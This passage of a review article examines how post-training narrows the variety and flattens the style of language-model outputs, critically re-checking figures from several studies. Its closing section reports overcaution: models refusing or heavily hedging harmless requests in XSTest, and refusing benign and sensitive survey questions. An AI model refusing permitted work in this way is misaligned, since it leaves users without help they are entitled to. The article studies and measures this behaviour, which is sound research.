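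Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the sameness. They made the Think models answer immediately by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. Their results for mathematics and most open-ended tasks support their conclusion that this recovers no variety, but their results for summaries contradict it. On summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and on one set of news summaries it rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The summaries also became much worse. On the Reddit posts, a judge model preferred them to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so the extra variety may consist largely of poor summaries.

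### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

Variety also falls when a model stops making mistakes. Suppose a base model answers a sum correctly in eight of sixteen attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other eight. A model that is right every time will vary less, and losing the errors does no harm. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance twice, once among all sixteen answers and once among only the correct ones.

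On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell by 0.094, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the finished Instruct model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. The ratio of the second drop to the first suggests that about 65% of the narrowing was genuine, because it also appeared among correct answers, and that the rest came from errors disappearing.

The researchers report that genuine narrowing made up 57 to 64% of the loss on mathematics, 83% on IFEval, where the model has to obey instructions such as a word limit, and less than 10% on HumanEval. These exact shares are not reliable. Applying the same division to the averages in the paper gives 60 to 71% on mathematics and more than 90% on IFEval. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, it gives 62 to 65%, while the text of the paper has 38%. The HumanEval figure also depends on very few correct answers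 from the base model, which solved only 14% of the problems even with sixteen attempts, according to the paper's pass@k results. The contrast between IFEval and HumanEval is large enough to hold despite these problems.

The IFEval result is more worrying for anyone who wants variety. Most IFEval prompts leave the content open, so many different texts can satisfy a constraint such as a word limit. The trained models satisfied the constraints more often, but the texts that did so became more alike.

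GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories, since stories have no correct answer. It preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories in a set of sixteen, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The RL-Zero models' stories were about as varied as the base model's, but won only about half of their comparisons.

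A reader who wants one story is probably better off with the trained model, though the measured margin may overstate its advantage. The researchers acknowledge that language models are imperfect judges of creative writing. GPT-4.1 also wrote some of the answers in the Instruct training data, so the judge, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, may prefer that style. But a reader who asks the trained model for sixteen stories gets fewer than three kinds, as does a magazine that receives stories from sixteen of the model's users with the same idea.

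On contested questions, the positions in the models' answers narrowed less than the answers' meaning, as measured by embeddings. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think model's embedding distance fell by 78%, but its contradiction score hardly changed, from 1.09 to 1.04. A score above 1 means that answers contradict each other more than they agree. The Instruct model's score fell to 0.95. The Think model still took different positions in similar-sounding answers, but the researchers could not tell whether it was representing several views or being inconsistent.

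### Was the sameness there already?

If much of the narrowing happens during SFT, the fine-tuning data might have created it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the data instead brought out preferences the base model already had. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes each of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, after each of three training stages (SFT, DPO and RLVR). On a scale where identical embeddings score 1, the average similarity between answers to the same request was already 0.71 to 0.81 after SFT, and was 0.81 to 0.84 after the final stage. In the samples the paper prints, all four models called time a river at every stage when asked for a metaphor about it.

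Later training seems to matter more than the paper suggests. The paper describes the increases in similarity after SFT as modest, but DPO raised similarity from 0.71 to 0.80 in the smaller Tülu 3 model. This reduced the average distance between answers by about a third, and the distance fell by nearly as much in the larger model. The requests also came from a set known to produce similar answers. The experiment did not include the base models, so it cannot show how much similarity SFT had added.

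To test what SFT adds, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 of the examples from *LIMA* plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors all had the form "X is a Y", and none was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors about each of these five subjects. Although the model had learned only the format, the most common image for a subject appeared in 39% of the metaphors on average. The most common image was a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia.

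Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each of the five subjects to the training data and repeated the test. When the added metaphor used the image the model already preferred, that image rose to between 48 and 92% of the model's new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12%. They also tried food images, such as time as a sandwich, but the model never adopted them, and rivers still made up 48% of its metaphors about time. They conclude that SFT can amplify a convergence but cannot introduce one.

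Their next test weakens the second half of that conclusion. The model did start to use the sandwich metaphor when roughly a thousand training examples included five to seven copies of it. An unlikely image needs more repetition than a likely one, as one would expect of any learner that already favors some outputs over others. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, since models converge on many answers that do not occur in their fine-tuning data. That argument is fair for the river metaphor but less convincing for a writing style that two teacher models repeat across 2.3 million answers.

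When the researchers repeated the injection experiment with full fine-tuning instead of a lighter method, the model again did not adopt the food images, but the images it had used most often became less common for all five subjects. The paper does not discuss this effect. For nostalgia, the share of photographs fell from 79% to 32%. A single odd example may weaken the model's habit without replacing it.

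The most direct evidence comes from base models, which can be as repetitive as chat models before any post-training. Fortier and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B three kinds of prompt. The first was simply "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the second put three well-known metaphors in front, such as life being a journey, and the third began with "Sure! Happy to help." to imitate an assistant. With the assistant opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of cases, while Olmo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%.

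With the plain prompt, though, the answers were much more varied. Llama's images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm, and it described nostalgia as "a form of schizophrenia" and as the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen. Some of this variety is only grammatical, since many completions did not follow the "X is a Y" form. But the prompt had a large effect even when the form was held constant. After three clichéd examples, 99% of the metaphors about time used a river or a thief, whereas after three less conventional examples, 71% used something else, spread over 26 different images.

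These results support a narrower claim than the paper makes. The base model has already learned how a helpful assistant would answer, including the assistant's clichés, along with many other ways of continuing a text. Post-training makes the assistant's way the default, so a plain request brings out repetition instead of the variety the base model also learned.

Post-training can also change which answer a model favours. The Olmo 3 base model used a thief most often, while all the Olmo 3 samples after post-training use a river. Fortier and colleagues found similar changes between versions of Llama, and suggest that a base model could converge on any of several answers, with the prompt or the fine-tuning data determining which.

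It is also unclear what "pretraining" covers here. Olmo 3's developers mixed instruction data into base training, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 converges so readily because its base training also included assistant-style text. They did not examine the pretraining data, and their training experiments used one model and five metaphors. They suggest that sameness may follow from the training objectives and so be hard to correct after pretraining, but this remains a hypothesis.

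### Fine-tuning that widens the answers

The partial recovery of the Instruct models suggested that fine-tuning can increase variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, tests this with answers from people. It measures the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between yes and no, two of them agree half the time. A model that answers yes 90% of the time agrees with itself 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), which is 1.64 times as often. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a higher ratio means it is less varied.

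The researchers fine-tuned four chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on responses to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the model had to choose an answer as a member of that group. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

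The fourth model started close to the human level of variety. A small amount of fine-tuning made its answers much less varied, with a ratio of 2.2 on one survey, before more data restored the variety. This agrees with the artificial-language experiment in the same paper, where small datasets could leave a model too narrow.

In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on human-written programs. They measured variety by comparing the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. Before this fine-tuning, two models were less varied than human programmers and two were more varied. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

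The paper also proves why this should happen. Let $p$ be the distribution of answers in the target population, $q$ the model's distribution, and $C$ the probability that two answers match. Then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The KL divergence on the right is the model's excess loss, the amount by which its average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss on that population. As fine-tuning reduces this excess loss, the model's variety has to approach the target's. The guarantee is useful only near the optimum, since the excess loss must be below 0.01 to guarantee that the two probabilities differ by less than 0.1.

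The theorem applies to any target, including a narrow one, so a model that learns the answers of two teacher models perfectly will be exactly as varied as the two teachers. SFT can therefore sharply reduce variety in the Think models and increase it on survey data, because in both cases the model takes on the variety of its training data. The survey experiments do not show that a developer could train a general assistant this way. Their models chose from listed options for a specified group, and collecting thousands of human answers for every sort of request would be much harder.

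### Less variety with the ability intact

None of the losses above means, by itself, that a model can do less. On GSM8K, the trained models' solutions became more alike, but every checkpoint still solved at least 94% of the problems within sixteen attempts. On harder geometry problems, the finished models solved 60% and 63% within sixteen attempts, compared with 50% for the base model.

The narrowing still reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and keeping the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's score from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points. Much of that difference arises because the Think model was already right most of the time.

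Karouzos and colleagues compared the Think model, run without its reasoning, with an RL-Zero model whose correct answers were twice as varied. Both solved about 49% of algebra problems on a single attempt. Voting across several attempts added 7 points to the Think model's accuracy and 15 to the RL-Zero model's, so extra attempts helped the more uniform model less.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is an exception to this pattern. The base model answered 28.5% of the questions correctly at least once in sixteen attempts, compared with 19 to 20% for the finished Think and Instruct models. Some correct answers had become less likely, but sixteen attempts cannot show that the finished models are unable to produce them.

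There is no count of problems solved for stories. The effective number of kinds fell from 6.9 to 2.6, so some kinds of story became rare when the prompt left the choice to the model. The researchers did not ask the trained models for the missing kinds, so it is unknown whether the models could have written them on request, would have needed a few examples first, or could not have written them at all.

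## Comparing texts: wording, tone, length and depth

To see how the prose itself has changed, and not just whether outputs have become less diverse, researchers give the same prompts to base models, post-trained models or people, and measure features such as grammar, word choice, emotion and length. Many of these studies compare chat models only with people, so any difference could come from pretraining, post-training or the prompt. Researchers need a comparison with the base model to isolate the effect of post-training.

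### A dense, noun-heavy style

Reinhart, Brown and colleagues studied both base and instruction-tuned models in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024). According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they gave six models 500-word passages written by people and asked for the next 500 words. They then counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("Keeping a fixed bedtime, she slept better") two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations, such as "the maintenance of a schedule" for "keeping a schedule", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. A classifier correctly identified which of the six models wrote a text, or whether a human did, 66% of the time, compared with about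 14% for guessing.

Reinhart and colleagues found that text from instruction-tuned models differs more from human writing than text from base models does, and that the differences persist in larger models. Post-training therefore seems to make a model's grammar less like that of human writing, though the comparison does not show which stage is responsible.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) largely confirms the pattern with newer models and several kinds of text, including conversation, academic prose and news. All the models used more nominalisations and participial clauses than people did, except the Qwen models on creative writing prompts. This exception suggests that the style depends on the developer's choices as well as the general method.

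Impersonal tone also shows in grammar. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays they wrote alone. "I slept badly for years" might become "Poor sleep is a common problem". Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, whereas people revising essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

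### Do raters like these words?

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigates why language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 125 in Instruct, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

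Some of the percentages are less informative than they look. Juzek and Ward report an 8,343% increase for "nuanced", but the base model used the word only about once in 2.3 million words (0.6 per million). The list of favoured words also includes "radar", which several abstracts discussed but which appeared only in the Instruct model's text.

To test whether raters prefer such words, Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts. They chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version used far more of these words than the other. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4% favoured the version with more of these words.

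A simple significance test makes chance an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01), but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They report a highly significant result, but it compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The preference may be real, but the experiment does not establish it.

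Even such a slight preference could affect a chat model. If a reward model learned it exactly, a β of 0.1 would turn a 52.4–47.6 preference into about 72–28. But this mechanism cannot explain why "nuanced" became so common. Raters chose the version with more favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants. The Instruct model had also been through instruction tuning, which they consider an unlikely cause. But if other models wrote some of the tuning examples, the Instruct model could have picked up their vocabulary without any rater liking it.

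### Percentages without a suitable baseline

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues against blaming RLHF. He had 13 existing models write essays on 15 topics, such as remote work and climate change, and measured 24 features of the writing, including headers, semicolons and "delve into". He expressed each feature's rate in the essays as a percentage of its rate in a large sample of human text. He also trained four small models.

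A value of 100% means that the model used a feature as often as the human text did. The average for headers was 16,853%, or about 169 times the human rate, but this does not measure an increase over the base model. Most of that average comes from OLMo-1B-Instruct, which had a value of 209,675%. The other twelve models averaged about 785%.

The choice of human text largely explains the extreme value. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with a text collection called Dolma, and the other models with the Pile. Headers are about 800 times rarer in Dolma than in the Pile. By his baseline figures, the OLMo output has only about 2.6 times as many headers as the Pile.

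His claim about RLHF is based on four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The table gives each model's average ratio across the features, where 1 matches the human rate.

| Model | Base | Instruct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra concludes from the high p-values that post-training does not worsen the style. But a high p-value means only that the test could not rule out chance, and this test had little power to do so. The ratios for individual features range from zero to the thousands, so one or two dominate each average. Three of the four averages rose, and even a thirteenfold rise was not significant. The Mistral pair also matched version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the Instruct model. No pair includes a checkpoint between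 SFT and preference training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

The Llama 3.1 8B base model used "delve into" at about 178 times the human rate, more than any other model in the study. Mahapatra attributes this to the request for an essay, which draws on formal, explanatory writing, whereas the human sample mixes many kinds of text. This explanation is plausible and agrees with experiments by Fortier and colleagues, in which an assistant-like opening made base models repetitive, so much of the measured difference may be between essays and other text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes a fairer method, which compares a model's continuation with a person's and scales the difference by how much two consecutive chunks of human text differ.

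These models used words such as "might", "could" and "perhaps" at 83% of the human rate on average, so by this measure they did not hedge more than people, contrary to a common complaint. Counting single words would miss other kinds of hedging, such as presenting both sides of a question.

### From melodrama to neutrality

The most detailed evidence on tone comes from fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human short stories, mostly from *The New Yorker*, partway through. They had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo base model and its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR each continue the stories. They then used a classifier to assign each sentence an emotion and compared the continuations with the real endings. The table gives the approximate share of sentences by emotion for the *New Yorker* stories.

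| Emotion | Base model | Human writers | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| Neutral | 13% | 29% | 45% |

The finished model is much more subdued than its base. Li and colleagues also say that post-training moved each of these shares further from the human level, but their figures do not support this. The share for conflict was 27 percentage points above the human level in the base model and 12.5 points below it in the finished model. For surprise and curiosity, the gap shrank from 12 points to 8, and for neutral sentences it was 16 points for both models.

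Their checks on other model families gave similar results. In continuations of *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 67.6% in the Qwen2.5 32B base model to 38.9% in its Instruct version. The human share was 41%, close to the Instruct version's, so by this measure a base model's emotional intensity is a poor standard for judging what an assistant has lost.

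The evidence that training makes a model's writing more uniform is stronger. Style varied six times as much across the OLMo base model's stories as across the human ones, about 0.84 times as much after SFT, and half as much after DPO. The SFT result is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues also changed the prompt, from the bare story to an instruction in chat format. They didn't change it again for the DPO step.

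The finished model also adapted its emotional register less to the story it was continuing. Human writers' use of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between *The New Yorker*, a set of workshop stories and a self-publishing site, while the finished model's continuations differed by only 3.3 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not ask readers whether the results felt flat.

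### Does RLHF make summaries neutral?

The OLMo model was trained with DPO and RLVR but not with RLHF in the strict sense. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) tested RLHF directly on summaries of news and Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, applied RLHF or DPO, and measured how much sentiment scores varied across the summaries. Low variance means most summaries have a similar tone. They also introduced Policy Attribution, which splits each training update into the parts due to the reward, the KL penalty and a limit on the update's size, then estimates how each part affects emotional words.

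Krasitskii and colleagues found that RLHF reduced sentiment variance by 12, 42 or 65%, depending on β. The variance was 0.210 after SFT and fell to 0.184, 0.121 or 0.073 after RLHF. They report the reduction as 30 to 40%, which is narrower than the range in their results.

A more serious problem is that the results are in the reverse of the expected order. The variance fell least with a β of 0.05 and most with a β of 0.2, but a larger β should keep the model closer to the SFT model and the variance closer to 0.210. The DPO results are reversed in the same way. The paper attributes the neutrality to the KL penalty, but a penalty that pulls a model towards its starting point cannot explain why it moves further away. A mislabelled setting or a fault in the training might account for the pattern.

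The attribution result does not establish the cause either. Krasitskii and colleagues say that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on emotional words. In their table, however, each component's positive and negative shares add up to 100%, so the 82% is the negative share of the KL penalty's own influence. The corresponding figures are 75% for the limit on updates and 58% for the reward. These figures do not show which component suppressed emotion most.

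In a small human evaluation, three annotators judged 50 pairs of summaries and gave the RLHF versions an average expressiveness score of 2.1, compared with 3.4 for the SFT versions. These RLHF summaries were probably more neutral, but the size of the effect and its cause remain uncertain.

Emotion is not always muted in model-written text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that model-written scientific text had more anger-related words and fewer trust-related words than the originals, though this pattern did not fully hold in a second set of paraphrased texts.

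The usual diversity scores may also miss emotional sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, examines how stories open and how feeling rises and falls in them. For example, a story about a lighthouse keeper and one about a baker could have very different words and embeddings but both open with the weather and move from grief to acceptance.

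The researchers found that story arcs and openings became more uniform even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. They tentatively attribute this to implicit signals in the preference data that favour certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies. If they are right, a developer could raise embedding diversity and still get stories with the same plot in different settings.

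### One long answer in place of several short ones

When a question asks for information, post-training may increase how much a single answer contains. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat, which had been through SFT and RLHF. They used 434 short questions on contested topics and 50 open-ended requests, many for advice. GPT-4 rated the depth of each answer from 1 to 5. On the contested questions, the base model averaged 1.49 and the chat model 4.48. The chat model's answers were also eleven times as long.

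The chat model's answers to any one question resembled each other more than the base model's did, so Lake and colleagues tested whether useful information had disappeared. They drew five base-model answers for each chat answer. GPT-4 scored how fully the chat answer covered each of the five, from 1 if the base answer contained completely new information to 5 if it added nothing. GPT-4 separately rated how helpful each base answer was. If post-training had suppressed useful information, many base answers should have been both helpful and poorly covered.

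The poorly covered answers tended to be unhelpful, such as a block of computer data that did not answer the question. The chat model also mentioned most of what the helpful answers contained. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training filters out bad answers and combines the good ones. A reader therefore learns more from asking once, but gets much the same answer each time if they ask five times.

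They also measured coverage by the share of words that two answers had in common, but this score penalises differences in length. A 149-word answer (the base model's average on the open-ended requests) contained entirely in a 552-word one (the chat model's average) would score only 27%, assuming neither answer repeats a word. The GPT-4 scores are more informative, but GPT-4 is also a post-trained model and may rate an odd but original answer as unhelpful. The questions also included no fiction, where a dozen separate stories are worth more than one answer that combines them.

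On the contested questions, GPT-4 also classified each answer as yes, no, both or other. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both and was more consistent across samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers several.

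This change helps readers who want an overview, but those who want an argument may find the result evasive. Giving both sides is not always more informative, because one of the questions, about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, doesn't have two credible sides.

### Does length inflate the depth ratings?

GPT-4 might have rated the chat model's answers as deep partly because they were long. That would bias the comparison, because the systems' answers differ so much in length. Lake and colleagues argue that GPT-4's known weaknesses, such as not using the whole scale, do not affect a comparison between similar systems, but this argument does not cover a preference for long answers. Their results also include GPT-3.5 Turbo and the base model with three worked examples in the prompt.

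| Model | Contested questions: words | Contested questions: depth | Open-ended requests: words | Open-ended requests: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 37 | 1.49 | 149 | 2.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 3.08 | 355 | 4.48 |
| Llama 2 base with examples | 203 | 3.18 | 261 | 3.46 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 412 | 4.48 | 552 | 4.72 |

On both sets of questions, the ranking by depth is the same as the ranking by length. But length doesn't fully explain the depth scores, because on the contested questions GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost as well as the prompted base model with half as many words. Some of the link between length and depth must also be genuine, since a 37-word answer has little room for reasons or examples. A fairer test would limit the chat model to 37 or 100 words and compare the depth of its answers with others of the same length. The three-point gap probably overestimates the difference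 in substance.

Preference training can reward length, as Lambert's before-and-after example of DPO suggests. Because such training amplifies small majorities, even a slight preference for long answers among raters could have a large effect. A language model used to evaluate the answers could have the same bias and score the longer ones as an improvement.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found that the depth of newer models' answers depends heavily on form. The researchers imposed simple restrictions on instruction-tuned models, such as a ban on commas and colons. A judge model rated the restricted answers 14% less comprehensive for Mistral, 23% for Llama and 40% for Qwen, and it preferred the unrestricted answer in 77 to 98% of comparisons. Some of this could again reflect the judge's preference for longer answers. But the same models answered the same questions more fully without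 the restriction, so a thin answer in an unusual format is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

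## What refusal training changes

An assistant can also give a thin answer because its developer trained it to leave things out. Refusal training can have four effects, and a study of one may reveal little about the others.

| Effect | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines harmful requests, as intended | It won't explain how to drug a stranger's drink | Share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer |
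| It declines harmless requests | It won't suggest ways to kill time on a sleepless night | Share of safe prompts that it refuses |
| It hedges or redirects in the answers it gives | It surrounds two lines about melatonin with warnings and advice to see a doctor | Counts of partial refusals, or helpfulness ratings |
| It gets worse at unrelated tasks | It solves fewer mathematics problems | Benchmark scores before and after training |

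### Harmless requests that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures refusals of harmless requests, using 250 safe questions worded like dangerous ones. Some contain a word with two meanings, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others mention a safe target or setting, such as gutting a fish or building a weapon in Minecraft. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by changing a few words in the safe ones, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

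They read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. For example, one model partially refused a question about killing time at an airport by objecting to harmful activities and then suggesting ways to pass the time. In the table below, a system prompt means standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation.

| Model | Safe questions: full refusal | Safe questions: partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full refusal |
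|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Meta removed Llama 2's original system prompt after criticism, including from an earlier version of this study. The weights stayed the same, but full refusals of safe questions fell by almost two thirds, and the model still did not fully comply with any unsafe question. Most of those refusals therefore depended on the system prompt as well as the training. Without the prompt, the model still refused some safe questions, including a request for help beating a partner at checkers.

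Röttger and colleagues think the models respond to individual words rather than to their meaning in context. If "killing" nearly always referred to violence in the safety examples, a model could learn to refuse any prompt that contains the word. They could not check this because Meta and Mistral had not published the training data.

A model that refuses many of these questions has a weakness, but one that answers them may still handle other harmless requests badly. The questions are all short, in English and without any earlier conversation. The models also date from 2023, so their refusal rates can't be used to judge current assistants.

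The study also shows that automatic counts of refusals can easily be wrong. A search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-4's refusal rate at 13.2%, compared with 8.4% when counted by hand, and it treated GPT-4's condolences on a dead hamster as a refusal. GPT-4, when used as a judge, undercounted partial refusals. It found only 5.6% for the original Llama 2 setup, where human readers found 21.6%. A study that relies on such a judge could miss most partial refusals.

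### Refusing questions about values

Researchers can also test models with opinion surveys, comparing a model's answers with what people in a country said. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It classed 47 questions as benign, such as how important family is, and 29 as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. The other 788 fell in between.

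The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The difference varied widely between models and reached 37.6 percentage points in ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones, so post-training does not inevitably cause extra refusals. Refusal rates did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The models answered most accurately about Palestine, but they also refused questions about it more often than questions about any other country.

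In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, the gap in refusal rates between sensitive and benign questions grew from SFT to DPO and again from DPO to RLVR. Olmo 3 32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after RLVR. Its base model had failed to answer 20.5%. SFT probably reduced the base model's tendency to continue the text instead of answering, before the later stages added refusals. It is unclear why RLVR, which rewards checkable results, would add so many.

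Some of these refusals were hedged answers. Zahraei and colleagues used a small language model to detect refusals, and three people checked 500 of the responses it flagged. They found a substantive answer in 27%, often a number after a disclaimer about lacking data. When the researchers corrected the labels, the average gap between sensitive and benign questions across all 26 models fell only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, so the gap is more reliable than the refusal rates themselves. A model that says it has no opinions because it is an AI may also be describing itself accurately, which could explain some refusals of benign questions.

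### Is the refused answer still in the model?

Zahraei and colleagues argue that the models often have a good answer to the questions they refuse. They call this the alignment veto, meaning that post-training blocks the answer without erasing the knowledge behind it.

Their test uses the probabilities at the first word of a refusal. Even when the model is about to write "I cannot", it assigns some probability to the possible answers, such as the digits 1 to 4. The researchers rescale these probabilities to sum to one and take the average answer, $\hat{y}$. They compare it with the survey mean for the country, $y$:

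$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

Suppose the survey mean is 2.0 on a four-point scale and the model's probabilities give a mean of 2.5. The error is half a point out of a possible three, so the score is 0.83.

On sensitive questions, the hidden answers behind refusals scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers models gave openly. The hidden answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 post-trained models. Their whole distribution was also closer to that of human answers, at a distance of 0.259 compared with 0.320 for the open answers, where 0 means identical.

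As Olmo 3 32B refused more over successive training stages, the accuracy of its open answers on sensitive questions rose from 0.599 after SFT to 0.670 after DPO, and was 0.667 after RLVR. This also suggests that training didn't destroy the model's knowledge, although accuracy could have risen because the model increasingly refused the questions it would have got wrong.

But the advantage of the hidden answers is small, at 0.028 on a four-point scale, and both scores are well below 1. The comparison also uses an average over probabilities for one side and whole-number answers for the other, and whole-number answers tend to lie further from a survey mean. When the researchers used probabilities for both and compared refusals with answers to the same question, the advantage was 0.025 (p = 0.025).

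They then repeated the test on a broader set of 222 questions that three language models had rated as sensitive. The difference in average scores disappeared, although the hidden distributions were still somewhat closer to the human ones. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the veto affects only the narrow set of topics that safety training targets. The original result may also depend partly on which 29 questions were used.

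Rescaling is also a problem because, if a model gives 99.9% of its probability to the opening of a refusal, the test scales up the remaining 0.1% and counts it as the model's opinion. The researchers found that when a model does answer, its answer matches the most probable option 92.5% of the time. This can't show that the leftover probabilities mean the same thing when the model refuses.

The scores also depend on how the options are labelled. Reversing the labels for Tülu 3 8B raised or lowered the score on a sensitive question by 0.147 on average, and moved the overall average by 0.07, more than twice the advantage in question. Zahraei and colleagues therefore do not rely on the hidden answer to any single question. Even a reliable advantage would show only that the model's probabilities resemble survey results, not that the model could explain a view or argue for it as well as its base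 model could.

Evidence from inside the models is also limited. In Tülu 3 8B, the researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared on 28.6% of sensitive questions and no benign ones, but found no reliable equivalent in Olmo or Llama. They acknowledge that training may both block an answer and partly overwrite the information behind it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise treats the idea that safety training leaves underlying representations partly intact as a hypothesis about particular models.

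Refusal was only part of the problem. The models often refused to answer 11 of the 29 sensitive questions but were fairly accurate when they did answer. They readily answered another nine, mostly about gender equality, but did badly on them, so fewer refusals would not have helped there.

### The cost to reasoning

Refusal training can also lower scores on tasks where there is nothing to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an existing model trained to reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions, using two kinds of safe response. One kind had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by an immediate refusal. The other, from the SafeChain dataset, had long reasoning about the request.

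| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long safety reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, to below its level before reasoning training. Training on the long responses lowered accuracy by 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly a third of the time. Because the two versions differed so much in safety, the table does not show how much each method would reduce accuracy for the same reduction in harm.

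Training on short refusals also lowered the scores of two other reasoning models by about 15 points each on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on long responses lowered one model's score by 1 point and the other's by 8. The model that lost 8 points became no safer (30.5% of its answers were harmful, compared with 29.5% before), so a loss of reasoning ability does not always come with a gain in safety.

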